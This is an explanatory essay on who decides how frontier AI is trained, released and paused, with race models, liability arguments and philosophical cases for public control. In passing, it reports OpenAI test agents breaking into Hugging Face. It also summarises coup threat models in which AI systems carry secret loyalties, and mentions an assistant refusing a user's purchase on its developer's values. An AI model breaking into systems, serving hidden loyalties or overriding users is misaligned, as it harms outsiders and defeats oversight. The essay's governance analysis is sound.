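# Democratic governance of AI research and development: how decision-making structures affect risk, and which reforms might reduce it

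## Who decides how frontier AI is built, and what democratic governance would mean

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and people inside those companies decide what to train, how to test it and when to release it. Democratic governance of AI research and development would give the public, or representatives accountable to it, authority over some of those decisions. Some US states have passed safety laws and the federal government tests some models before release, but no American developer formally needs a licence to train or release a frontier model.

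The arrangement matters for safety because most of the people a bad decision would hurt have no part in making it. Economists call a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker an externality. How serious an externality becomes depends on the decision structure, meaning who has authority over the decision, what they know, what they gain or lose by it, and who can overrule or remove them. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) compare AI developers with BP, whose cost-cutting led to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. They expect fierce competition to push developers towards similarly rash choices, but they present this as a reasonable assumption and do not test it.

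### Who makes the decisions today

OpenAI has published enough about its procedures to serve as the main example. Other developers may divide authority differently among their staff and directors.

The company makes the first decision, which is whether to start or continue a large training run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally the documents would amount to a safety case, the evidence-based argument about risk used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still writing the framework. No federal agency has to approve the run. President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*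 (White House, 2 June 2026) set up voluntary testing, and nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. Yet training and testing can harm outsiders before a company releases the model. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has since restructured its research systems to cut them off from the live internet.

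The company also chooses the safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what protections a model needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. The framework grades capabilities by danger, with "Critical" the highest grade. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached that grade in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI both set the threshold and judged whether its own model met it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had also begun to rewrite the framework two weeks before the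 Astra announcement.

None of that proves the judgement was lax. The designation brought stronger safeguards, and Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. That figure illustrates the externality, because OpenAI bears the overhead while much of the benefit goes to people outside the company who are spared cyberattacks.

A company can use a model internally long before releasing it to the public. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before outsiders get access. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these determinations, which leaves unclear how often the group does so. Government has the least visibility at this stage, even though a model can cause harm before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts a model's development, storage and use, as well as its deployment, as possible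 sources of severe harm. Internal use also matters for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. If that process outran human supervision, it would affect people far beyond the company. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, acknowledges that policymakers have limited visibility into this kind of progress and calls for periodic outside assessments that would cover highly capable internal deployments.

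Government comes closest to having a say when a model is about to be released. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let a federal testing centre examine new models before release, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later made similar agreements, as The Decoder reported in *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The June order added a scheme that lets developers give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Formally, the developer still decides, though this may be less clear in practice. The White House finalised the scheme in August but had not published it when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto" licensing system and notes that the public does not know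 which models it covers or who has access to its text.

The testing centre is poorly equipped to act as a check. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it has no permanent director, has stopped publishing its research, and receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's funding. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

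Congress could move authority over deployment from developers to the government. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026 would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models for 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* also reports that a developer could proceed if the government missed its deadline. Democrats won both chambers in that month's elections and have promised oversight of AI companies, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found that it was still unclear what form any AI legislation would take. A release benefits users and the developer's shareholders, but it can also harm people who have never used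 the product if it helps someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

The decision to pause belongs to the company too. During 2026 OpenAI paused some internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because by its own account it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A developer that pauses gives up revenue and perhaps its lead over rivals, and the public goes without whatever good the model would have done. If the developer goes ahead, everyone bears the risk. Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have since signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. The signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026 and "will aim to" have an independent board committee review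 compliance by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The company hires the auditor and the committee belongs to its own board, so neither gives the public control over the decision to pause.

OpenAI sees an emerging consensus in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It would build on that consensus with a federal duty to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". That wording seems to exclude a break-in by a model still being tested, like the one in July. If so, people outside the company who bear the risk and might want to protect themselves would depend on the company choosing to disclose such an incident.

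A company's board can overrule or dismiss its executives, but how much that power matters depends on who owns the company. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal doubt that it matters much. In *AGI and Democracy* (2024, though its cover says March 2023), they argue that once investors have put tens of billions of dollars into a company, the investors' financial interests will determine its agenda, whatever its corporate structure. Their only example is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days.

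### Input and control

Several developers have asked the public for its views. Anthropic had a roughly representative group of Americans propose and rate principles for an AI system to follow. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic trained a research model on the resulting principles and used one of them in training a model it released. This is democratic input, in which a decision-maker collects public views but remains free to ignore them. Under democratic control, the public or its accountable representatives have the authority to set the agenda and make binding decisions. Ovadya and colleagues have drawn up a scale of the steps between the two.

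Lazar and Pascal argue that giving people more input does not give them control, because "accepting inputs presupposes controlling the agenda and dictating where inputs are welcome." For example, a company that asks people which values its chatbot should express has already decided to build the chatbot, and it has not asked whether to train the next one. They expect the gap between input and control to matter most where the public interest conflicts with the return on investment, such as in decisions about where to obtain training data and how to filter it.

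OpenAI holds that democratic processes, rather than any single laboratory, should determine the pace of AI innovation. In September 2026 it wrote that any move to fully autonomous self-improvement must depend on "informed democratic choices" (Business Today, *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*). Its blueprint would make federal testing compulsory for the most capable models before public release. But the testing centre could only recommend changes, not approve or block a release, and if it ran late the developer could deploy without penalty. OpenAI says it would limit the centre's power because a new institution must first build up competence, and because several sources of expertise are better than a single gatekeeper.

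By the definitions above, if Congress passed such a law, it would control the rules (who must submit to tests and audits, and what they must disclose), but the government would still have only input into each release. The Gottheimer bill would go further by making the recommendations themselves a condition of most releases.

A legislature might leave release decisions to the companies and still be in control, if it made that choice openly and could reverse it. Something similar could be said of the present arrangement, since an elected president chose in the order not to create a licence. A federal veto that officials exercised in secret would be government control, but it would have only a weak claim to be democratic, because voters can hardly hold officials to account for a testing scheme whose text they have not seen.

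### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

AI companies often use the word "democratise" to mean something other than democratic governance. Seger and colleagues sorted the usage into four meanings. Democratising use means making AI tools easy for many people to obtain. Democratising development means letting more people help to design and build the systems, as when more than 1,000 volunteers spent a year on BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. Democratising profits means sharing them more widely, for example through a "windfall clause", which binds a company to donate a meaningful part of its profits in any year when they exceed a threshold such as 1% of the world's economic output. Democratising governance, the subject here, means spreading influence over decisions about whether, how and by whom AI should be used, developed and shared.

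These aims can conflict. A drug-discovery model is very useful to a fairly small group of pharmaceutical researchers, but others can use it to design toxins. If the public preferred to restrict such a model, democratic governance would mean less access. Open release is also hard to reverse, because once people have downloaded a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), no authority, public or private, can easily recall them. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers case by case, and a week later somebody leaked them.

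Seger and colleagues argue that governance takes precedence over the other three because wide access is good only where it accords with the interests and values of the people it affects. That is a philosophical position, and anyone who thinks people have some claim to a useful technology regardless of what the majority prefers will disagree. The distinction between access and governance is sound either way, since a company can give a billion people a chatbot without giving any of them a say in what it trains next.

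### Two claims

People defend democratic control of AI on the grounds that it would reduce harm and that those who must live with the results have a right to it, even if it made them no safer. Ovadya and colleagues list three common justifications for democracy: it makes the use of power legitimate, it respects people's moral equality and guards them against domination, and it can produce better decisions by drawing on what many people know. The third supports the claim that democratic control would reduce harm, while the first two mainly support the claim that people have a right to it.

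Either claim could be true without the other. Voters might demand faster development than the executives would have chosen, or a legislature might take so long to write rules that they fit only the previous generation of models. People would then have a right to a form of control that made them less safe. An expert agency insulated from voters might also prevent more accidents than any elected body, and someone who cared only about harm should then prefer the agency.

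The separation is imperfect because people disagree about which risks are acceptable. Seger and colleagues include risk thresholds among the questions whose answers will vary with culture, context and values. The claim about harm is easiest to test on outcomes that nearly everyone considers bad, such as deaths, break-ins to computer systems, or the loss of human control over an AI system.

There are several kinds of evidence. Formal models can show that a decision structure produces risk if the actors behave as the model assumes. Earlier hazardous research provides real cases of public control, but in fields that differ from AI. Company documents show who holds formal authority. Incident reports show what happened under that authority, but not what would have happened under another arrangement. Surveys record what people want, while deliberation experiments record what people recommend after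 hearing evidence, though these recommendations are usually not binding. The record of lawmaking shows whose wishes became rules. All these findings can inform the argument over whether people have a right to control how frontier AI is built, but only philosophical reasoning can settle it.

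## Formal models of how decision structures create risk

Developers who would all prefer to be careful may still cut back on safety if each expects a rival to get ahead. Economists and philosophers have built formal models of this race, of situations where any one actor can act alone, and of risks whose harm falls on other people. There is an informal argument that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, but no comparable model of that danger.

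### Races between developers

Much of the later work on AI races starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

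A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The value of μ determines how much a team can gain by skimping on precautions. When μ is high, capabilities vary widely, so cutting precautions will seldom change who wins.

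Suppose that none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is the teams' enmity, so the team gains εse/μ. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, an expected loss of ε/n. At the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, the gain equals the loss, so s = μ/(en). The probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en. As long as that probability is above zero, doubling either the number of teams or their enmity halves the precautions they take.

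Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own only | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
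| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

It is surprising that information makes things worse. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that can see a rival close behind will cut its precautions to stay in front. (A leader that can see it is far ahead can afford to be careful, but close races happen often enough to outweigh this.)

Adding teams usually increases risk, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With μ = 6 and enmity 0.5, the risk is 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the most useful interventions would be encouraging groups to merge and building trust between them.

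The model leaves out a lot. Its teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to each other afterwards. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so nothing can go wrong during testing. The model also excludes people outside the teams.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They too found that more firms meant more risk, and they identified a critical number of firms above which firms keep racing even though reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a negative expected payoff for them. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe caused by a rival would hit the firm anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Below that critical number, giving each firm more resources can make the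 race safer, since firms spend some of them on precautions. A cap on computing power could therefore increase risk in a concentrated industry.

In their model, a firm that can credibly commit to going slowly should lead its rivals to slow down too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives less reason for hope. In its model, whether rivals respond to a little restraint depends on how large the prize for leadership is compared with what a lab would earn without it. When one lab adopts the slow pace that would be best for all of them, the others slow down only part of the way to that pace.

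Gan also tried to estimate how much difference a common rule would make. In his model, three labs start with AI that automates coding and work toward AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. When the labs race, the transition takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe along the way is 75%. When one rule binds all three, it takes 69 months and the chance is about 6%.

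Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the speed he had assumed, so these figures are not forecasts. His comparison of remedies is more useful. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%, because the labs would respond by racing harder. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the risk would fall to 12%, even if each lab still ignored most of the danger it creates for the others. Making each lab count all of that danger, but leaving the contest in place, would lower the risk to 33%. Gan therefore expects the White House accord, which puts no limit on speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

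*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models whether two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a rule requiring it. Each firm can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that the firms don't affect, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can hold each other to a safe pace out of self-interest. At intermediate levels, either outcome can be an equilibrium, so the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

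Secrecy makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a firm that hides its internal progress until it deploys a product can build up a lead before its rival notices. When progress is visible, each firm can respond to a rival speeding up by speeding up too, and that threat keeps both slow. Information is dangerous in *Racing to the Precipice* because the teams act only once, so they can respond to news of a close rival only by taking more risk. Since AI companies can revise their plans many times, Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to their situation, at least until the final stretch of a race.

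Some evidence suggests that people behave roughly as these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory game in which participants based their choices on their opponent's previous choices and on who was ahead. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants' attitudes to risk did not explain the pattern alone. The stakes were far lower than those a company's board faces.

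### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong forum post by a philosophy teacher, argues that the AI race is usually a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. People who think a slowdown is impossible often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected.

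Which game it is depends on the probability of doom. Suppose that winning the race is worth 1, losing it −1, doom −9, and a mutual pause 0, and that if both sides build, each has an even chance of winning. With a 5% chance that the winner's AI causes doom, the expected payoffs (A's first, then B's) are:

| | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −1.4, 0.5 |
| **A builds** | 0.5, −1.4 | −0.45, −0.45 |

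If B pauses, A prefers to build (0.5 against 0), and if B builds, A also prefers to build (−0.45 against −1.4). B reasons the same way, so both build and both end up worse off than if they had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With a 20% chance of doom the payoffs become:

| | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −2.6, −1 |
| **A builds** | −1, −2.6 | −1.8, −1.8 |

Now A prefers to pause if B pauses, and prefers to build only if B builds. A mutual pause is stable once each side believes the other will pause. The game changes from the first kind to the second when building alone stops being attractive, which happens when the probability of doom reaches W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the badness of doom. This threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

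The post's title is too strong, since the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is low enough. A stag hunt can also end with both sides racing. In the second table, A should pause only if A thinks B is at least 44% likely to pause. With a 12% chance of doom, the game is still a stag hunt, but the confidence required rises to 81%. An agreement would therefore need very good verification when the risk is just above the threshold for a stag hunt. Landemore and Tang (2026) use the same game in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* to argue for a global citizens' assembly.

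The payoffs are those of whoever decides, so changing who decides can change the game. An executive who wants to win as much as he fears doom is in a prisoner's dilemma until the risk reaches 50%. Members of the public, who gain less from one particular company coming first, could be in a stag hunt at a risk of 5%. One commenter on the post observed that building superintelligence quickly could determine whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives more or less forever. That would make winning more valuable to the leader, who would then race at higher levels of risk.

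Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, extended this kind of analysis to two states of unequal strength. In their model, each state either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If losing control of AI would be harmful enough, both states pause out of self-interest. If it would be less harmful, they may be in a stag hunt, where each will pause only if it expects the other to, or in a race where neither would gain by pausing alone. Such a race is most likely when the two are nearly level. In another case, the leader prefers to pause, but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

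How a laggard behaves probably depends on how hostile the rivals are. According to Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. This result looks more reassuring than that of the laboratory game, but it concerns when a state deploys a technology, while players in the game chose how carefully to develop one.

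### Actors who can go ahead alone

A harmful project can go ahead even if nobody is racing and everyone means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes several agents who care only about the common good, each of whom can launch an initiative that affects all the others. If each follows their own judgement, the initiative will go ahead more often than it should, because one agent who overestimates its value is enough to launch it.

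Suppose a project's true value is −1, so it should not happen. Five actors each estimate the value with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1, and each favours the project if their estimate is above zero. Each actor has a 16% chance of wrongly favouring it. If any one actor can proceed alone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%. If the project needs a majority, the chance that it goes ahead is 3%, because at least three of the five have to make the same mistake.

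If the project's true value is +1 and any one of the five can veto it, the project has a 58% chance of being blocked, because each of them has a 16% chance of wrongly objecting. Majority rule cuts the chance of blocking it to 3% as well.

| Rule for five actors | Bad project goes ahead | Good project fails | Chance of either mistake if all five share the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one can go ahead | 58% | 0.01% | 16% |
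| A majority decides | 3% | 3% | 16% |
| Any one can veto | 0.01% | 58% | 16% |

The last column shows how much the results depend on the actors' errors being independent. If all five actors make exactly the same error, they act as one, and the voting rule makes no difference. AI companies read the same papers, run many of the same tests and hire from one another, so their errors are probably considerably correlated. If so, both the curse and the benefit of voting are smaller than the example suggests.

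*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares the problem to the winner's curse at auctions, where the winning bidder may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. The most optimistic of the five actors will on average overestimate the project by 1.16, which is enough to make a project worth −1 look slightly good. An actor who understands this can correct for it by demanding stronger evidence. If each of the five proceeded only when their estimate exceeded about 0.83, the chance that somebody launched the bad project would fall to 16%, the same as for a single actor. If they instead pooled what they know by averaging their independent estimates before deciding, the chance of error would be 1.3%, which is better than voting.

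The example assumes that everyone is equally well informed. If the voters' errors had a standard deviation of 2, each would wrongly favour the bad project 31% of the time, and a majority of five would do so 17% of the time. Five poorly informed voters would do about as well as one expert. A very large group with independent errors would almost never be wrong, but people in large groups read the same newspapers and share political loyalties, and adding voters does not correct a mistake that most of them share.

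Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone should be less willing to do so than their own judgement suggests. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that Bostrom and colleagues themselves admit the historical record does not support the principle. Their model applies as much to an employee who leaks evidence of danger as to a company that releases a dangerous AI system, and societies often have reason to be grateful to such employees.

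Collective decisions seem most justified when an action is hard to undo, such as publishing an AI model's weights, because a majority that wrongly rejects a release can reverse its decision later. The formal model also assumes, too generously, that companies care only about the common good. A company that expects to profit from a project will go ahead on a lower estimate of its value to everyone else.

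### Costs that fall on other people

A decision-maker who pays for only part of the harm will take too much risk. Suppose a company with $50 billion in assets is considering a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. Even if the law holds the company fully liable, it can lose only its $50 billion, so its own expected loss is 1% of that, or $0.5 billion. A $2 billion precaution that removes the danger would leave society $8 billion better off in expectation, but the company $1.5 billion worse off.

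A company that cannot pay for all the damage it might do has too little reason to be careful, and will also take up dangerous activities that it would avoid if it had to bear their full cost. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 paper by Steven Shavell. Stricter liability does not help once the damages exceed the company's assets. Compulsory insurance would help up to the amount insured, as long as the insurer could pay and charged more for riskier behaviour. Without such insurance, someone has to require the precautions in advance.

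Human extinction would leave nobody to sue, but it would also kill the executives and shareholders, so they have their own reasons to avoid it. They may still take more risk than the public would like if they expect a larger share of the benefits.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models how much extinction risk a planner should accept in exchange for economic growth. In the example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and people at today's income value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. The planner can run the AI for as long as seems worthwhile, then stop it and keep the gains.

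Another year of AI is worth having as long as the growth rate g is greater than δv, where δ is the annual risk and v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. The planner therefore stops when v reaches g/δ, which is 10 here. Since v starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, the stopping time depends on how long v takes to reach 10.

When the planner stops depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and v equals 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption relative to today. It reaches 10 only when people are 55 times richer, which takes 40 years and carries a cumulative extinction risk of 33%. If extra wealth loses its value faster (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, compared with 1 for logarithmic utility), the planner stops after four and a half years, with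 people 57% richer and a cumulative risk of about 4%.

So a planner could accept a one-in-three chance of extinction or only a one-in-25 chance, depending on a single parameter that economists dispute. The result is just as sensitive to the annual risk. If that risk is 2%, the stopping point falls to v = 5. A year of life is already worth 6, so even the planner with logarithmic utility never switches the AI on.

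With the higher coefficient, there is a limit to how much extra wealth can improve people's welfare. Using the same numbers, even unlimited wealth would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most one in seven. Extra years of life do not lose their value in the way that extra consumption does, so a planner who expected AI to cure ageing would accept more risk than one who expected only growth.

Jones's reasoning implies that the rich should be more cautious than the poor, since they have less to gain from further consumption and as much life to lose. On this view, a billionaire who raced to develop AI purely for the money would be making a mistake. The leaders of AI companies presumably want something else, such as influence over how the technology turns out, or believe that a rival would handle it worse. Voters in a poor country might reasonably accept a risk that rich voters would refuse.

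### Concentrated power

If more competitors make a race more dangerous, one remedy is to have fewer. In Gan's calculation, two racing labs run a 53% risk of catastrophe, and three run a 75% risk. But a project with no rivals would hold a great deal of power, which it might misuse.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize control of a state, even an established democracy. They think the most likely leaders of such a coup are the heads of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Their argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields that matter for taking power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They describe three routes, which could also be combined:

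- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them. A coup today needs the cooperation of many people, and any of them might refuse.
- Somebody involved in building a system could give it a secret loyalty. If other institutions then relied on the system, it could serve that person while appearing to serve them, and the loyalty would be hard to detect.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them to plan a coup or develop weapons, with nobody outside able to match them.

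The need for other people's cooperation works like a set of vetoes on a coup, and replacing those people with AI loyal to the coup's leaders would remove the vetoes. If a coup needs 20 officers, and each independently has an even chance of going along with it, the chance that all of them do is less than one in a million. If loyal AI takes over the work of 18 of them, the chance rises to one in four. Officers do not really decide independently, since many will join whichever side seems to be winning, so the true difference must be smaller.

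The report argues about what could happen, without measuring how likely it is. The argument also depends on AI taking over work that people still do. But companies already have some exclusive access whenever they use a new model internally before release.

Transferring control to government would not remove the danger of a coup, because heads of state are among the likely coup leaders. A president with exclusive control of the best systems would need the cooperation of fewer people than a company executive who still had to overcome the army. Requiring the consent of several people who do not depend on one another would help, for instance before anyone changes what a military AI system will obey. Veto rules are a bad way to make most decisions because they block so many good projects, but they make more sense where almost every project they might block would be a disaster.

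### What follows for democratic control

The race and unilateral-action models support collective decisions, and the liability calculation supports making decision-makers bear the losses they cause, but neither conclusion requires democracy. In the five-actor example, a single appointed official would cut the chance of launching the bad project from 58% to 16%, and a panel of five equally informed experts voting by majority would cut it to 3%. The common rule in Gan's model is an agreement that maximises the labs' joint payoff and gives no weight to consumers or to losses outside the industry, so a cartel could adopt it.

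A cartel would still be risking other people's lives. Neither the labs in Gan's model nor the company with $50 billion in assets has reason to count those people's losses. If those people had authority over the decision, they could insist that their losses be counted. An expert agency could also count them, if it had the right instructions and followed them. The safety argument for democratic control therefore depends partly on whether voters would hold such an agency to its purpose better than anyone else could, which these models do not cover.

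Giving authority to a national electorate does not end the race either. In *Racing to the Precipice*, when nobody knows anyone's capability, precautions depend on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity, which is 1 when a team regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster. Five companies with an enmity of 0.4 are therefore as dangerous as two countries with an enmity of 1. If two countries brought five such companies under democratic control, and each country's voters came to see a foreign victory as no better than a disaster, the risk would not change.

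Voters can also ignore costs that fall abroad. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so if a catastrophe killed the same share of people in every country, American voters who cared only about American lives would count about one death in 25. Most of the profits from American AI companies, meanwhile, might stay in the United States. These voters would probably still be more careful than a company that considered only its own assets, but they would be imposing risk on people in other countries much as the companies now impose it on the American public.

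## Arguments for and against public control of AI research

The formal models give reasons to make some decisions about AI collectively, but they do not show who should take part. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) divides arguments for democracy into instrumental ones, which rest on its results, and non-instrumental ones, which do not. The paper is about who should choose the values AI systems follow, but most of its points also apply to decisions about what to build.

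### A say for everyone affected

The most familiar argument for public control is short:

1. People should have a say in decisions that affect their interests.
2. Decisions about training and releasing frontier AI affect nearly everyone's interests.
3. So nearly everyone should have a say in those decisions.

Philosophers call the first premise the all-affected principle. Robert Goodin defended it in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) as an answer to the question of who should belong to a democracy's electorate. A democracy cannot settle that question by vote, because somebody must first decide who may vote on it. Applying the principle can also be circular, because who is actually affected depends on which option wins, and that depends on who votes. Goodin therefore counted everyone whom any possible option might affect, and concluded that in principle nearly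 everyone in the world should have a vote on nearly everything. Since that is impractical, he considered alternatives such as making countries compensate the outsiders they harm.

Being affected by a decision is not enough to give someone a right to vote on it, as Robert Nozick showed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with the example of four men who want to marry the same woman. Her choice will matter enormously to all of them, but none of them has a right to vote on it. The example does not rule out a narrower principle, that people have a claim to a say when a decision exposes them to serious harm they have not agreed to. The rejected suitors lose nothing they had a right to, whereas someone killed by a virus that an AI system helped to design loses their life, which they did have a right to.

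The narrower principle still covers catastrophic AI risk, but it may not require a vote on each decision. Pedestrians don't vote on whether a particular driver sets out, but they can vote for the legislators who set the speed limit. Similarly, the public could have a say in the rules for training runs without approving each run.

Steingrüber and Baum examine a related argument, that the values of AI assistants should be decided democratically because developers can coerce users through them. For example, an assistant might refuse to buy meat because its developer disapproves of meat. If the user can easily switch to another assistant or walk to a shop, the developer has not coerced anyone, any more than a vegan supermarket coerces its customers. They conclude that a market of assistants with different values could remove the coercion, and with it this argument for democratic control.

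That remedy does not work for catastrophic risk, because people cannot escape the danger from one model by switching to another, and adding competitors usually makes a race more dangerous. The argument from coercion is therefore stronger for decisions about frontier research than for decisions about chatbot values, which Steingrüber and Baum had in mind.

They also ask what justifies the democratic procedure itself, since "one person, one vote" is a moral assumption that some of those affected may reject. This is a difficulty, but it applies at least as much to leaving the decision to a chief executive.

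### Permission to pursue AGI

Lazar and Pascal think that most debate about regulation starts too late, with guardrails for a project that the public never approved. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AGI could change economies, politics and culture more than any earlier innovation.
2. In a democracy, the people or their representatives should make choices of that size.
3. Building AGI is a choice, because societies can stop a technology, as they did with human cloning.
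4. So the public should decide whether anyone may pursue AGI at all.

Lazar and Pascal find it "self-evidently undemocratic" for a few companies to make this choice alone, but this is less evident than they suggest. Liberal societies usually let people do what the law does not forbid, and legislators step in when they see harm. No electorate, for example, authorised electricity, the computer or the internet. A defender of prior permission can reply that this practice suits technologies whose harms people can correct afterwards, and that AGI may not be one of them. That reply appeals to safety, so the case for prior permission does not rest on legitimacy alone.

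They also treat AGI as an exception because, even if developers could keep it under control, institutions would be tempted to hand over administration, and eventually the choice of priorities, to a system that governed better than most people. They argue that formal human oversight would not prevent this, because decades of research on automation show that people are bad at supervising a machine and taking over at critical moments. Later voters might then be unable to reverse the decision. This is possible but not inevitable, since many democracies let central banks set interest rates without giving up elections.

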